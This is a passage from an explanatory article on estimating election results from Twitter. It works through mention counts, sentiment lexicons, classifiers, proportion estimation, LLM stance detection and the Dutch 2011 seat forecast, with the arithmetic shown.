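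These users often tweet in response to the news. On half the days between 1 July and 22 September 2013, the FDP received fewer than 434 mentions. On its busiest day it received 18,465, nearly a quarter of its total for all 84 days. The AfD received a third of its mentions on a single day. Jungherr and colleagues matched many of the peaks in party hashtags to events. Use of hashtags for the CDU, CSU and SPD jumped on 1 September, when the leaders debated on television. Use of the FDP's jumped on 15 September, when the party lost all its seats in the Bavarian state parliament, and stayed high during the last week of the national campaign while people speculated about whether it would also lose all its seats in the national parliament.

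The FDP shows why bad news is so damaging to the method. Its share of mentions was almost the same in both elections, 17.2% of the six-party count in 2009 and 16.6% of the eight-party count in 2013, but its vote share fell by more than two thirds. Defeat and ridicule kept people talking about the party while its voters left. In such a case, mentions per vote rise because the number of mentions holds steady or increases while the number of votes falls.

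Jungherr and colleagues concluded that tweets measure attention to politics, which sometimes goes with support and sometimes does not. They criticised earlier studies for testing only convergent validity, meaning whether mentions agreed with votes or polls. A good measure also needs discriminant validity, which means showing that it is not really tracking something else related. For example, temperature rises along with ice cream sales in summer, but a thermometer does not measure sales.

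They then compared each party's daily share of mentions with its standing in the polls. If mentions measured support, the two should have moved together. Same-day correlations for party names used as keywords ranged from −0.11 to 0.20, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They also shifted one of the series by up to four days, in case tweets led or followed the polls, but found no consistent link. The Greens lost about 4.5 points in the polls over the campaign, while their share of mentions rose by about 1.6 points.

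This is strong evidence about 2013, but Jungherr and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from it. The campaign was uneventful, the polls hardly moved, so there was little change for any measure to track, and few Germans used Twitter. They expected mentions to do better where the parties that dominate elections also dominate the online debate, or where one candidate is an overwhelming favourite. In the first case, mentions per vote are roughly equal across parties, and in the second, the errors are too small to change the winner. A researcher cannot confirm from the tweets alone that an election fits either case.

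### Automated and coordinated accounts

Automated accounts and groups of people who agree to push the same hashtag can also distort a count of mentions, even if only a few accounts are involved. An account that posts every ten minutes publishes 144 tweets a day, or 5,472 over the 38 days of the original German study. The CSU had 5,748 mentions in that study. One such account naming the CSU in every tweet would have raised the party's share of mentions from 5.6% to 10.4%, compared with its vote share of 6.9%.

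The 2009 data contain weak evidence of automated accounts. Links appeared in 45% of messages from people who tweeted once and 68% of messages from the 84 busiest accounts. Accounts that automatically publish headlines would produce this pattern, but so would party press offices and volunteers who share every article about their side. Removing every very active account would exclude these volunteers along with the automated accounts.

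For years Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users, a figure Elon Musk disputed in 2022. Even with an accurate figure, researchers could not tell how much such accounts distort a vote estimate. The 84 busiest accounts in the German data were 0.6% of the users and wrote 21% of the tweets, so 5% of accounts could write a very small part of the political discussion or most of it. To measure the distortion, researchers would need to know what the accounts posted, when, and which parties they named.

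### What outsiders can observe now

Outside researchers had much of that information when the early studies appeared. Since X ended free access to its data in 2023, they have mostly had to rely on surveys, such as Pew's and Törnberg's, that show who uses the platform and how often they say they post. These surveys do not record which parties people name, so they cannot be used to calculate a party's mentions per vote. Boutopoulou notes that Meta also shut CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year after X's change, and describes the result as a "post-API" environment.

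The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main legal way for researchers to regain access to platform data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which covers a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that Article 40 of the law requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to provide this access. It calls the requirement helpful but not a perfect solution. The law ties access to research on "systemic risks", a category that includes harm to elections. A study of automated accounts in a campaign fits that purpose far better than an attempt to forecast the result, although both would need the same tweets.

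X has until January 2027 to widen researchers' access under the plan the European Commission accepted. Until it does, most outsiders can only estimate how many mentions each party receives and from whom, although X can calculate these figures.

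## How methods judge whether a tweet supports a party

In 2013, some German Twitter users showed whether they supported or opposed a party by adding a plus or minus to its hashtag, as in #cdu+ and #cdu-. Most tweets carry no such sign, so researchers have to infer the author's side from the text.

Methods can misjudge which party a tweet supports if they rely on its sentiment, meaning whether its wording is positive or negative. The tweet "I'm voting Labour because I can't stand David Cameron", written while Cameron led Britain's Conservatives, has negative sentiment. Its stance, meaning whether its author is for or against a particular party, is for Labour and against the Conservatives. A tweet has one overall sentiment but can have a different stance towards each party, and a vote estimate needs the stance. Researchers nevertheless began with sentiment because a computer can score it with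 a list of words.

### Scoring tweets with word lists

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words marked positive or negative. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, used one with about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. From a billion tweets posted in 2008 and 2009, they selected those containing a topic word such as "jobs" or "obama". They marked a tweet positive if it contained any positive word and negative if it contained any negative word, so a tweet could be both. The score for each day was

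sentiment ratio = positive tweets on the topic / negative tweets on the topic

The ratio jumped about from day to day, so they averaged it over a longer period, usually 15 days, before comparing it with polls.

| Topic word | Poll | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| jobs | Gallup, consumer confidence, 2008–2009 | 0.73 |
| job | Gallup, consumer confidence, 2008–2009 | 0.10 |
| economy | Gallup, consumer confidence, 2008–2009 | 0.07 |
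| obama | Approval of President Obama, 2009 | 0.73 |
| obama | Support for Obama in election polls, 2008 | −0.08 |

The high figures are less impressive than they look. Obama's approval and the ratio both declined during 2009, and any two series that decline together will correlate. The ratio did follow consumer confidence through the slump of 2008 and the recovery of 2009. But when O'Connor and colleagues used it to forecast the Gallup figure a month ahead, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual figure, compared with 0.804 for forecasts from earlier Gallup figures alone and 0.810 for forecasts that combined the two. The method also worked with the word "jobs" but not with "job", and they could not explain why. Cody, Reagan and colleagues, in *Public opinion polling with Twitter*, later used a different word list and again found a good match with several surveys, so the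 link with slow-moving public moods is probably real.

The method failed on the election polls, the test closest to a vote estimate. The sentiment ratio for "mccain" should have fallen when the ratio for "obama" rose, but the two moved slightly together. The share of all tweets containing "obama" did better, with a correlation of 0.79 with Obama's support in the polls. However, the share containing "mccain" also correlated with Obama's support, at 0.74. O'Connor and colleagues suggested that both names rose with election news, most of which was good for Obama that year.

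They also found that the program misclassified many individual tweets. The lexicon lists the noun "will" as mildly positive, so the program marked thousands of tweets positive for containing the verb. Removing "will" and several similar words made little difference to the results.

To measure how often such a program is right, someone has to read the tweets. Chung and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?*, did so for the January 2010 special election to the US Senate in Massachusetts. The Democrat, Martha Coakley, had 54% of the mentions, but the Republican, Scott Brown, won with 52% of the vote. Chung and Mustafaraj labelled 2,325 tweets by hand, using only tweets from users who gave Massachusetts as their location and had posted once, to come closer to one vote per resident. They then scored the same tweets with the lexicon that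 O'Connor and colleagues had used, and published a breakdown of 2,217 of them.

| Label given by hand | Tweets | Scored positive | Scored negative | Scored neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a candidate | 1,007 | 461 | 114 | 432 |
| Opposes a candidate | 580 | 180 | 191 | 209 |
| Neutral | 630 | 254 | 110 | 266 |

The lexicon classified 41% of the tweets correctly, fewer than the 45% that would have been correct if every tweet had been marked as supportive. It scored hostile tweets as positive almost as often as negative, so its scores were nearly useless for separating a candidate's critics from supporters.

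A much larger lexicon, SentiWordNet, raised the accuracy to 47%. It correctly labelled 69% of the supportive tweets but marked 44% of the hostile ones positive and only 30% negative. Some errors came from the lexicon itself, which listed "glad" and "won" as negative, so a tweet celebrating Brown's victory was misclassified. Others came from how the program matched words. It misclassified a tweet hoping that Coakley "loses" because it did not reduce words to their basic forms. It also counted a voter's disbelief at Brown's win ("How is this POSSIBLE?!") as positive because "possible" is a positive word.

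### Whether the errors cancel out

O'Connor and colleagues accepted that their program misread many tweets but argued that this hardly mattered for an average. With enough measurements, they wrote, "these errors will cancel out". A short formula tests the claim. Suppose that a share p of the tweets about a party are truly positive. The method catches these at a rate t and wrongly marks the other tweets positive at a rate f. Then

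observed positive share = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Collecting more tweets reduces the random variation in the observed share of positive tweets, but that share approaches t·p + f·(1 − p), which is generally not p. Here p is the true share of positive tweets, t is the fraction of them that the method detects, and f is the fraction of other tweets that it wrongly counts as positive. The errors cancel only if the positive tweets it misses, (1 − t)·p, equal the others it wrongly includes, f·(1 − p).

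In the Massachusetts data, the lexicon marked 461 of the 1,007 supportive tweets positive, so t is 46%. It also marked 434 of the other 1,210 positive, so f is 36%. The observed share was 40%, 5 points below the true share p of 45%. The formula can also be written as f + (t − f)·p, and t − f is only 10 points, so a ten-point rise in the true share would raise the observed share by only one point. The method would report 36% if no tweets were supportive and 46% if all of them were.

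These errors do less harm when researchers follow one topic over time, as O'Connor and colleagues did. If t and f stay constant, the observed share still rises when the true share rises, only by less, and the size of the swings does not affect a correlation. An election estimate, however, has to compare parties at a single moment. In an invented election, parties A and B each have 10,000 mentions; 6,000 of A's mentions support A, and 3,000 of B's support B.

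| | Party A | Party B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly supportive | 6,000 | 3,000 | 67% |
| Marked supportive, with t = 80% and f = 20% for both | 5,600 | 3,800 | 60% |
| Marked supportive, with f = 50% for B only | 5,600 | 5,900 | 49% |

If the error rates are the same for both parties, the method narrows the gap between them but keeps them in the right order. If B's opponents write in a way that the method often mistakes for praise, the error rate f rises to 50% for B, and B overtakes A. Even ten million mentions of each party would give the same percentages. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a footnote, warning of errors that correlate with opinion, for example if some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse.

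### Checking against declared votes

Gayo-Avello (2011), in *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, measured these error rates for real voters. He collected 250,000 tweets that 20,000 users posted during the 2008 presidential campaign and tried to infer how each user would vote. On election day, a website called TwitVote asked people to tweet their vote with the hashtag #twitvote. About 2,000 of his users did, and 86.6% of them had voted for Obama.

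He tried four methods. The simplest assigned each user to the candidate they mentioned more often. The second scored tweets with the lexicon from O'Connor's study and assigned the user to the candidate with the better score. The third, "Vote and Flip", also accounted for negating words such as "not". The fourth, semantic orientation, scored phrases by their association with tweets from people who had announced how they would vote.

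Precision is the share of users assigned to a candidate who had voted for that candidate. As a baseline, Gayo-Avello randomly assigned 86.6% of users to Obama, matching the overall split.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision, Obama | Precision, McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed guessing | 76.8% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Lexicon | 61.9% | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| More frequent mention | 50.7% | 82.4% | 7.8% |
| Vote and Flip | 50.6% | 92.7% | 10.7% |
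| Semantic orientation | 36.7% | 92.3% | 15.6% |

Counting mentions did worse than guessing on every measure. The lexicon was slightly more precise than guessing for both candidates, but 82% of the users it assigned to McCain had voted for Obama. All four methods were less accurate overall than guessing. The McCain figures come from fewer than 300 declared voters, and people who announce their vote may tweet differently from others, but these gaps are too large for either limitation to explain.

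We can also calculate t and f from the published percentages if we treat Obama voters as the positive cases and assume that these two methods assigned every user to a candidate.

| Method | Obama voters assigned to Obama (t) | McCain voters assigned to Obama (f) |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent mention | 55% | 76% |
| Lexicon | 64% | 51% |

Three quarters of McCain's voters mentioned Obama more often than their own candidate. Users who mentioned Obama more often than McCain were therefore less likely than average to have voted for Obama, the opposite of what would be true if mentions indicated support.

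The lexicon did at least favour Obama more among his own voters than among McCain's, but at these rates it would give him 51% of a group that had all voted for McCain and only 64% of a group that had all voted for him. This largely explains why Gayo-Avello's state estimates, which used the lexicon, gave Obama between 60% and 68% in all seven states, while his real share ranged from 44% in Texas to 62% in California.

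The misreadings even made the forecast more accurate. The declared votes alone overstated Obama's share by an average of 35 points per state, because so many of the users who declared a vote were Democrats. The lexicon wrongly counted many of them as McCain voters, and the estimate for all users was off by 13 points. Gayo-Avello concluded that researchers should always check whether their method is no better than a random classifier. He and two colleagues tested lexicons again the same year and, according to his later review, found them only slightly better than a random classifier.

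### Learning from tweets that people have labelled

A classifier is a program that learns which words go with which label from examples that people have labelled. If the word "canvassing" appears in 3% of the tweets labelled as supporting a party and 1% of those labelled as opposing it, its presence triples the odds that a tweet supports the party rather than opposes it. A simple classifier multiplies such ratios for all the words in a tweet, adjusts for how common each label is, and chooses the most likely label. Unlike a lexicon, it can learn that an apparently neutral word is hostile in a particular campaign.

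Semantic orientation, the last of Gayo-Avello's four methods, worked on a similar principle. The phrases most strongly opposed to Obama included the names of people his critics tried to link him with, such as the historian Rashid Khalidi. "Paris Hilton" counted against McCain, who had compared Obama with her in an advertisement. No general word list would include either name, and neither would have been much use four years later. So researchers need newly labelled tweets for every campaign, with enough examples of each label for every party, including small parties that few people tweet about.

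The labels also limit how well a classifier can do, because people disagree about them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read 100 tweets about a party, each finds 30 of them supportive, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A classifier that agreed with either reader on 80 tweets would match that reader's labels as often as the other reader did, so a reported accuracy of 80% means little without knowing how often people agree with each other.

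Sarcasm is one reason readers disagree about tweets and programs misjudge them. *Every tweet counts?* (Ceron, Curini and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "what a nice rip-off!", which contains both a positive and a negative word but is clear to any reader at once. Other sarcastic tweets have no negative words, and a reader who does not know the author may take them literally.

Gayo-Avello describes a study in which Mejova and colleagues (2013) trained modern classifiers on labelled tweets about the Republican candidates for president in 2012. Accuracy was low, and sentiment on Twitter showed little relation to the polls. The researchers also found a great deal of humour and sarcasm, especially in negative tweets. If people are sarcastic mainly about parties they dislike, sarcasm raises f in the error formula much more than it lowers t, and it does so most for the parties that people ridicule.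 The FDP, which got thousands of mentions in 2013 after losing its seats in Bavaria, is the kind of party that would look more popular than it was.

### Estimating the proportions directly

A vote estimate requires only the share of tweets in each category, not a label for each tweet. In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Hopkins and King (2010) estimate that share without classifying individual texts. They point out that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still give badly biased proportions.

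People first label a sample of tweets by opinion. A computer then records the word profile of every tweet, meaning which of a set of words it contains. If S stands for the word profiles and D for the opinions, then

P(S) = P(S|D) · P(D)

P(S) is how often each word profile occurs in the whole collection, which the computer can count. P(S|D) is how often each profile occurs among tweets of a given opinion, which comes from the labelled sample. P(D), the share of tweets holding each opinion, is the only unknown, and solving for it gives

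P(D) = P(S|D)⁻¹ · P(S)

With one word and two opinions, the share of tweets holding each opinion can be found by simple arithmetic. Suppose that 40% of the labelled tweets supporting a candidate contain the word "change", and 10% of the rest do. In the whole collection, 28% of tweets contain it. If p is the share of tweets that support the candidate, then 0.28 = 0.40p + 0.10(1 − p), so p = 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%. This is the error formula solved for p, with "contains the word" in place of "marked positive". The word "change" would be a poor classifier, since most supporting tweets don't contain it, but the method still works as long as the word's two rates are known. In practice, researchers use many words, which gives more equations than unknowns, and look for the proportions that fit them best.

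The labelled sample does not need to match the proportions of opinions in the whole collection. A researcher could label 200 supporters and 200 opponents of a candidate whom most users oppose. But supporters and opponents must each use words the same way in the sample as in the rest of the collection. If opponents start mocking the slogan after the labelling, and 16% of them now write "change", the word appears in 30.4% of all tweets and the estimate of support rises from 60% to 68%.

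The method also needs words whose rates differ clearly between opinions, because it divides by that difference. With the Massachusetts lexicon the difference was 10 points, so a one-point error in the observed share would become a ten-point error in the estimate. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) identify problems both when language is too similar across categories and when it changes between the labelled texts and the rest.

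Ceron and colleagues applied the method to the French elections of 2012. They collected 244,000 tweets from the nine days before the presidential run-off and estimated 54.9% for François Hollande, who won with 51.64%, so the MAE was 3.26 points. The last published polls were all closer, with estimates between 52% and 53.5%. Predicting the same result as in the previous run-off would have given an error of 4.7 points and the wrong winner.

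The first round of the legislative election in June was harder to predict because many parties were standing. From 79,300 tweets posted in the final week, Ceron and colleagues estimated the parties' national vote shares with an MAE of 2.38 points. Polls that week had an average error of 1.23 points, and predicting a repeat of the previous result would have given an error of 4.68. The estimate was too high for the far left and too low for the National Front, the main party of the far right. They suggested that older far-right voters were scarce on Twitter and that others were reluctant to declare their support, problems that even a perfect measure of the opinions in the tweets would not have corrected.

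They also made separate estimates for 13 cities and compared them with the results in 46 electoral districts there. The MAE ranged from 2.70 to 8.23 points. On average, the error was about a quarter of a point lower for every additional 1,000 tweets, which suggests that large samples help. But in their model, more tweets were associated with larger errors when abstention was above roughly 48%, perhaps because many people who declared a preference online did not vote.

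The same technique gave mixed results in tracking the popularity of Italian leaders in 2011. The share of positive tweets followed the surveys closely for the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, with a correlation of 0.93, and fairly closely for Pier Luigi Bersani, leader of the main opposition party. For Pier Ferdinando Casini and Gianfranco Fini, the correlation was zero. Each correlation is based on seven surveys or fewer.

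The French results are the best in this group of methods, and they beat the baseline twice. This is partly because the people who labelled the sample could recognise irony and tell whom a tweet supported. However, the method does not label individual tweets, so a researcher cannot use it to count each user once, or to give more weight to older users, without estimating the proportions again for each group.

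### Stance detection by large language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made labelling individual tweets practical again. A researcher gives the model a tweet and a target, such as Labour, and asks whether the author is for the target, against it or neither. Because the model was trained on vast amounts of text, it can often do this "zero-shot", meaning without any labelled examples. The question names the party, so the answer is the author's stance on that party, not the sentiment of the tweet. The model can therefore label the tweet about Labour and Cameron as for one party and against the other, which is impossible with a lexicon.

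*PolitiSky24* (2025) tested several models on posts about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from the 2024 election, taken from Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. The best model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3, was right in 81.2% of cases. It was right in 75.7% of cases in favour of a candidate and 66.8% of neutral cases, so it must have done better than 81.2% on cases against a candidate. The task differs from the one in Massachusetts because the labels describe users rather than individual tweets, but 75.7% is a large improvement on the 46% of supportive tweets that the lexicon caught there. DeepSeek-Chat-v3 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

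In the same study, the macro F1 score was 72.6% for Harris and 66.2% for Trump. Macro F1 averages performance over the three labels, counting rare labels as much as common ones. The labels were less reliable for Trump, and errors do not cancel when reliability differs between candidates.

Giving the model more context can help. Sucu and colleagues found in *Read Between the Lines* (2025) that adding information about the user raised accuracy on posts from a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%. The benefit seems less consistent for tweets. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026), Beck, Yazdani and colleagues tested different kinds of context on four sets of tweets, one of them German. A short description of the target, written by a language model, consistently improved accuracy. Details about the user had mixed effects and sometimes made the results worse. Including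 the user's other tweets could also lower accuracy, because many of them were irrelevant. For an election estimate, the safest addition is therefore probably a few lines about each party and its leaders, which take almost no effort to write.

A method with better average accuracy can still make errors that favour one side. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. The answers changed with the name. The models tended to be too positive about politicians of the left and too negative about those of the far right, and the bias was stronger and more consistent in larger models. In the formula, this means that t and f depend on the party, and a larger model could widen the difference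 between parties.

Replacing the real names with invented ones partly reduced the problem. But it makes stance detection harder, because a model's output can no longer be used to identify the party a tweet is about when an invented name replaces "Cameron". Another remedy is to label a few hundred tweets by hand for each party, measure t and f for that party, and solve the formula for p. This works better with a language model than with a lexicon, because the gap between t and f is wider, so the correction magnifies mistakes less. But it brings back hand-labelling for every party in every campaign.

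## From labelled tweets to vote shares: the Dutch election of 2011

Knowing which tweets support or oppose a party leaves a second problem, which is how to turn those labels into vote shares. The easiest solution is to repeat the mention count using favourable tweets only. If P_i is the number of positive tweets about party i, then

positive share of party i = P_i / Σ P_j

### The share of positive tweets

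Bermingham and Smeaton (2011), in *On Using Twitter to Monitor Political Sentiment and Predict Election Results*, tried this on the Irish general election of 25 February 2011. They collected 32,578 tweets about the five main parties during the last two and a half weeks of the campaign, and trained a classifier on 7,203 examples that nine people labelled. Ireland was in an economic crisis, and only 12% of those examples were positive.

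Over the whole collection, the positive share had an MAE of 5.76 points and the ordinary mention share 5.58, while the polls had an average error of 1.61. Bermingham and Smeaton repeated the comparison with eight other sets of tweets, such as those from the last 24 hours or the most recent 1,000. Across all nine sets, the positive share came closer to the result than the mention share in six, but its error was never below the 5.58 points from counting every mention in the whole collection. It did worse than the mention share on the most recent 1,000 tweets, perhaps because only about 120 of them were positive, spread across five parties.

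Counting only positive tweets still favours parties that people discuss a great deal, because the number of positive tweets about a party is its number of mentions multiplied by the fraction of them that are positive. A party with 5,000 mentions, 10% of them positive, has 500 positive tweets. A better-liked party with 1,000 mentions, 40% of them positive, has 400 and comes second. There is a sign of this in the Irish data, for which Bermingham and Smeaton also calculated each party's share of the negative tweets. That share ought to be a poor guide to votes, but its MAE over the whole collection was 6.58, less than a point worse than that of the positive share.

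The estimates were too high for the Green Party and too low for Fianna Fáil, traditionally the largest party. The Greens had many mentions partly because people were commenting on how little support the party had, which the classifier did not pick up.

Bermingham and Smeaton then combined mention shares, positive shares, negative shares and each party's ratio of positive to negative tweets in a single equation, and chose the coefficients that best matched the polls. The equation's average error was 3.67 points against those polls but 5.85 against the election result, slightly worse than counting mentions. Gayo-Avello's review lists 3.67 as the error against the election result, which makes it look as though sentiment cut the error by a third.

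### Crediting attacks to the other candidate

The positive share ignores hostile tweets, although they also contain information about votes. In a race between two candidates, someone who attacks one of them will probably vote for the other. Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter*, built this into a formula for US Senate races:

share of candidate 1 = (pos₁ + neg₂) / (pos₁ + neg₁ + pos₂ + neg₂)

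Here pos₁ and neg₁ are the numbers of positive and negative tweets about candidate 1, and pos₂ and neg₂ are the same numbers for the opponent. The counts exclude neutral tweets and tweets that named both candidates.

In an invented race, candidate A has 300 positive and 500 negative tweets, and candidate B has 200 positive and 100 negative.

| Measure | Calculation for A | A's share |
|---|---|---|
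| Mention share | 800 / 1,100 | 73% |
| Positive share | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Two-candidate formula | (300 + 100) / 1,100 | 36% |

Abusive tweets about a candidate lower that candidate's estimate under the two-candidate formula, raise it under the mention share, and have no effect on it under the positive share. The two-candidate formula still depends on a program that recognises abuse, and it assumes that critics of one candidate will vote for the other, though some will stay at home. It correctly predicted the winner in three of six Senate races in 2010, the same number as counting mentions.

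It also needs exactly two candidates. When eleven parties are standing, a tweet against one of them could come from a supporter of any of the other ten, and the researcher has no rule for dividing it. Splitting it equally gives absurd results. In the Dutch data described below, roughly 1,000 of 3,280 tweets were hostile. An equal split would give the small Party for the Animals about 100 of these, on top of the 63 tweets that named it. That total would be worth three or four Senate seats, but the polls gave the party one.

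### Counting and cleaning the Dutch tweets

Tjong Kim Sang and Bos discarded hostile tweets in their study of the Dutch provincial elections of 2 March 2011, in which voters chose the representatives who would elect the 75 senators in May. The study covered eleven parties: the liberal VVD, the social democratic PvdA, the Christian democratic CDA, the anti-Islam PVV, the Socialist Party (SP), GroenLinks (GL), the social-liberal D66, ChristenUnie (CU), the Party for the Animals (PvdD), the orthodox Protestant SGP and the pensioners' party 50Plus (50+). They divided 74 seats among these parties and gave the remaining one to the OSF, an alliance of regional parties that Twitter users hardly ever named. The OSF had also won one seat in each of the two previous elections.

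They developed the method on tweets from a single day, 16 February, two weeks before the vote. They tested each step by calculating the seat offset from the average of two polls published that week, by Politieke Barometer and the pollster Maurice de Hond. An offset of zero would mean that the tweets matched the polls, whether or not the polls were right.

The first step, a plain count, gave the PVV 2,227 of the 9,127 mentions, or 24.4%, and 18 of the 74 seats. The next columns of the table show the results of keeping only tweets that named one party, keeping only each user's first tweet, and applying both rules. The last column adds the sentiment weights.

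| Party | Polls | Raw count | One party per tweet | One tweet per user | Both rules | With sentiment weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | 12 | 18 | 22 | 17 | 19 | 13 |
| VVD | 15 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| CDA | 9.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| PvdA | 13 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SP | 7.5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| GL | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| D66 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| CU | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
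| PvdD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SGP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50+ | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OSF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offset from polls | | 21 | 29 | 22 | 25 | 23 |

Both cleaning rules are reasonable. A tweet naming several parties is hard to count as a vote for any of them. In one example from Tjong Kim Sang and Bos's presentation of the paper, a user asked in which Rotterdam pub they could watch the evening's debate with people from nine parties. Keeping one tweet per user brings the count closer to one vote per person. This mattered because the ten busiest users posted 377 tweets with party names that day, about 5% of the total.

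Nevertheless, each rule moved the estimate further from the polls. Dropping tweets that named several parties raised the PVV from 18 seats to 22, compared with 12 in the polls. Those tweets spread mentions fairly evenly across parties, so without them the count depends more on which party people single out, and in 2011 that was the PVV. Keeping only one tweet per user took a seat from the PVV, but it also took one from the PvdA, which already had too few, and gave GroenLinks one it should not have had. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos kept both rules, saying they still believed in normalizing the counts, which is a defensible principle but one their results did not support.

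### Sentiment weights

Tjong Kim Sang and Bos had no reliable program for judging the sentiment of Dutch tweets, so they each labelled the same 1,678 political tweets by hand, marking whether each tweet was negative towards the party it mentioned. They agreed on 1,333 tweets, with a kappa of 0.59, and discarded the rest. After they removed tweets that named several parties and repeated tweets by the same user, 534 non-negative and 227 negative tweets remained.

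A party's sentiment weight is the fraction of its labelled tweets that are not negative. The VVD had 89 such tweets and 42 negative ones, so its weight was

89 / (42 + 89) = 0.68

They multiplied each party's tweet count by its weight, which removes the expected number of hostile tweets without anyone reading them all. Unlike the positive share, the weighted count includes neutral tweets, such as news reports and questions, as support.

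| Party | Tweets after cleaning | Sentiment weight | Population weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | 811 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| VVD | 552 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| CDA | 521 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| PvdA | 330 | 0.69 | 1.76 |
| GL | 322 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| SP | 314 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| D66 | 207 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CU | 104 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| PvdD | 63 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| SGP | 39 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| 50+ | 17 | 0.93 | 2.93 |

The effect of weighting on a party's seats depends on how its weight compares with the average of 0.70. The VVD and the CDA had weights close to the average, and their seats did not change. The PVV's weight was 30% below average, and its estimate fell from 19 seats to 13, one more than in the polls. This is the study's best result for sentiment analysis, because half the tweets about the PVV were attacks and the weight removed most of the excess seats.

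But most of the seats taken from the PVV went to the wrong parties. The SP and GroenLinks gained two each, leaving GroenLinks with nine seats, compared with four in the polls. The PvdA lost another seat and was now six short of its polled total. The total offset fell from 25 to 23, equivalent to moving one seat to the right party. Random error in the weights could easily produce a change of that size. A sample of 131 tweets has a margin of error of about eight points, so the VVD's true weight could have been anywhere from 0.60 to 0.76, enough to change its total by more than a seat in either direction.

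The weights look fairly stable. Tjong Kim Sang (2012), in *Twitter in The Netherlands*, gives earlier scores based on more than 4,000 labelled tweets, and for nine of the ten parties in both lists these are within 0.07 of the later scores. The remaining problem is that dislike of the PVV was only one of several ways in which the people tweeting differed from the people voting.

### Population weights

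Another difference was age. About 63% of Dutch Twitter users were between 10 and 29 years old, compared with 24% of the population, and many of the youngest could not vote. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos would have liked to give older users more weight, but Twitter profiles did not state a user's age. They chose instead to correct each party's total until it matched the polls. If q_i is the party's share of the 74 seats in the polls, then

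population weight of party i = q_i / (party's share of the sentiment-weighted tweets)

For the PVV, 811 tweets multiplied by 0.49 leaves 397, out of 2,285 for all parties. The polls gave it 12 seats, so its weight was

(12/74) / (397/2285) = 0.162 / 0.174 = 0.93

The PvdA, which had far fewer tweets than its poll standing implied, received a weight of 1.76, and GroenLinks, which had far more, received 0.47. The calculation uses no information about who was tweeting, despite the name "population weight". Each weight makes up the whole difference between a party's tweets and its polls, whether the cause was users' ages, mistaken labels, automated accounts or chance.

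With these weights the offset fell from 23 seats to 2. Each weight is a party's poll share divided by its tweet share, so multiplying it by the same tweet share gives back the poll share. The remaining 2 seats come from rounding, because the two polls averaged to a half seat for four parties. The drop is therefore not evidence of how well tweets measure opinion. Counts unrelated to politics would also have reached an offset of 2 once their weights had been fitted to the polls.

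### The forecast for 2 March

Tjong Kim Sang and Bos then tested the same weights on new tweets. They started with the 64,395 political tweets from the week before the election, 23 February to 1 March, and had 28,704 left after applying the cleaning rules. They counted the mentions of each party, multiplied each count by the two weights and converted the products to seats. The table compares their estimate with the election result, the last polls and a control run described below.

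| Party | Result | Tweets | Politieke Barometer, 1 March | De Hond, 1 March | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVD | 16 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| PvdA | 14 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| CDA | 11 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| PVV | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| SP | 8 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| D66 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GL | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CU | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 50+ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SGP | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
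| PvdD | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OSF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Offset from result | | 18 | 14 | 14 | 8 |

The tweet estimate was 18 seats off, while the polls by De Hond and Politieke Barometer were each 14 off. Part of this gap came from a voting incident that moved a seat from D66 to the SP after the public had voted. Without that incident, the tweets would have been 16 seats off, De Hond 16 and Politieke Barometer 14. In vote shares, the tweet estimate had a mean absolute error of 1.45 percentage points, which looks respectable.

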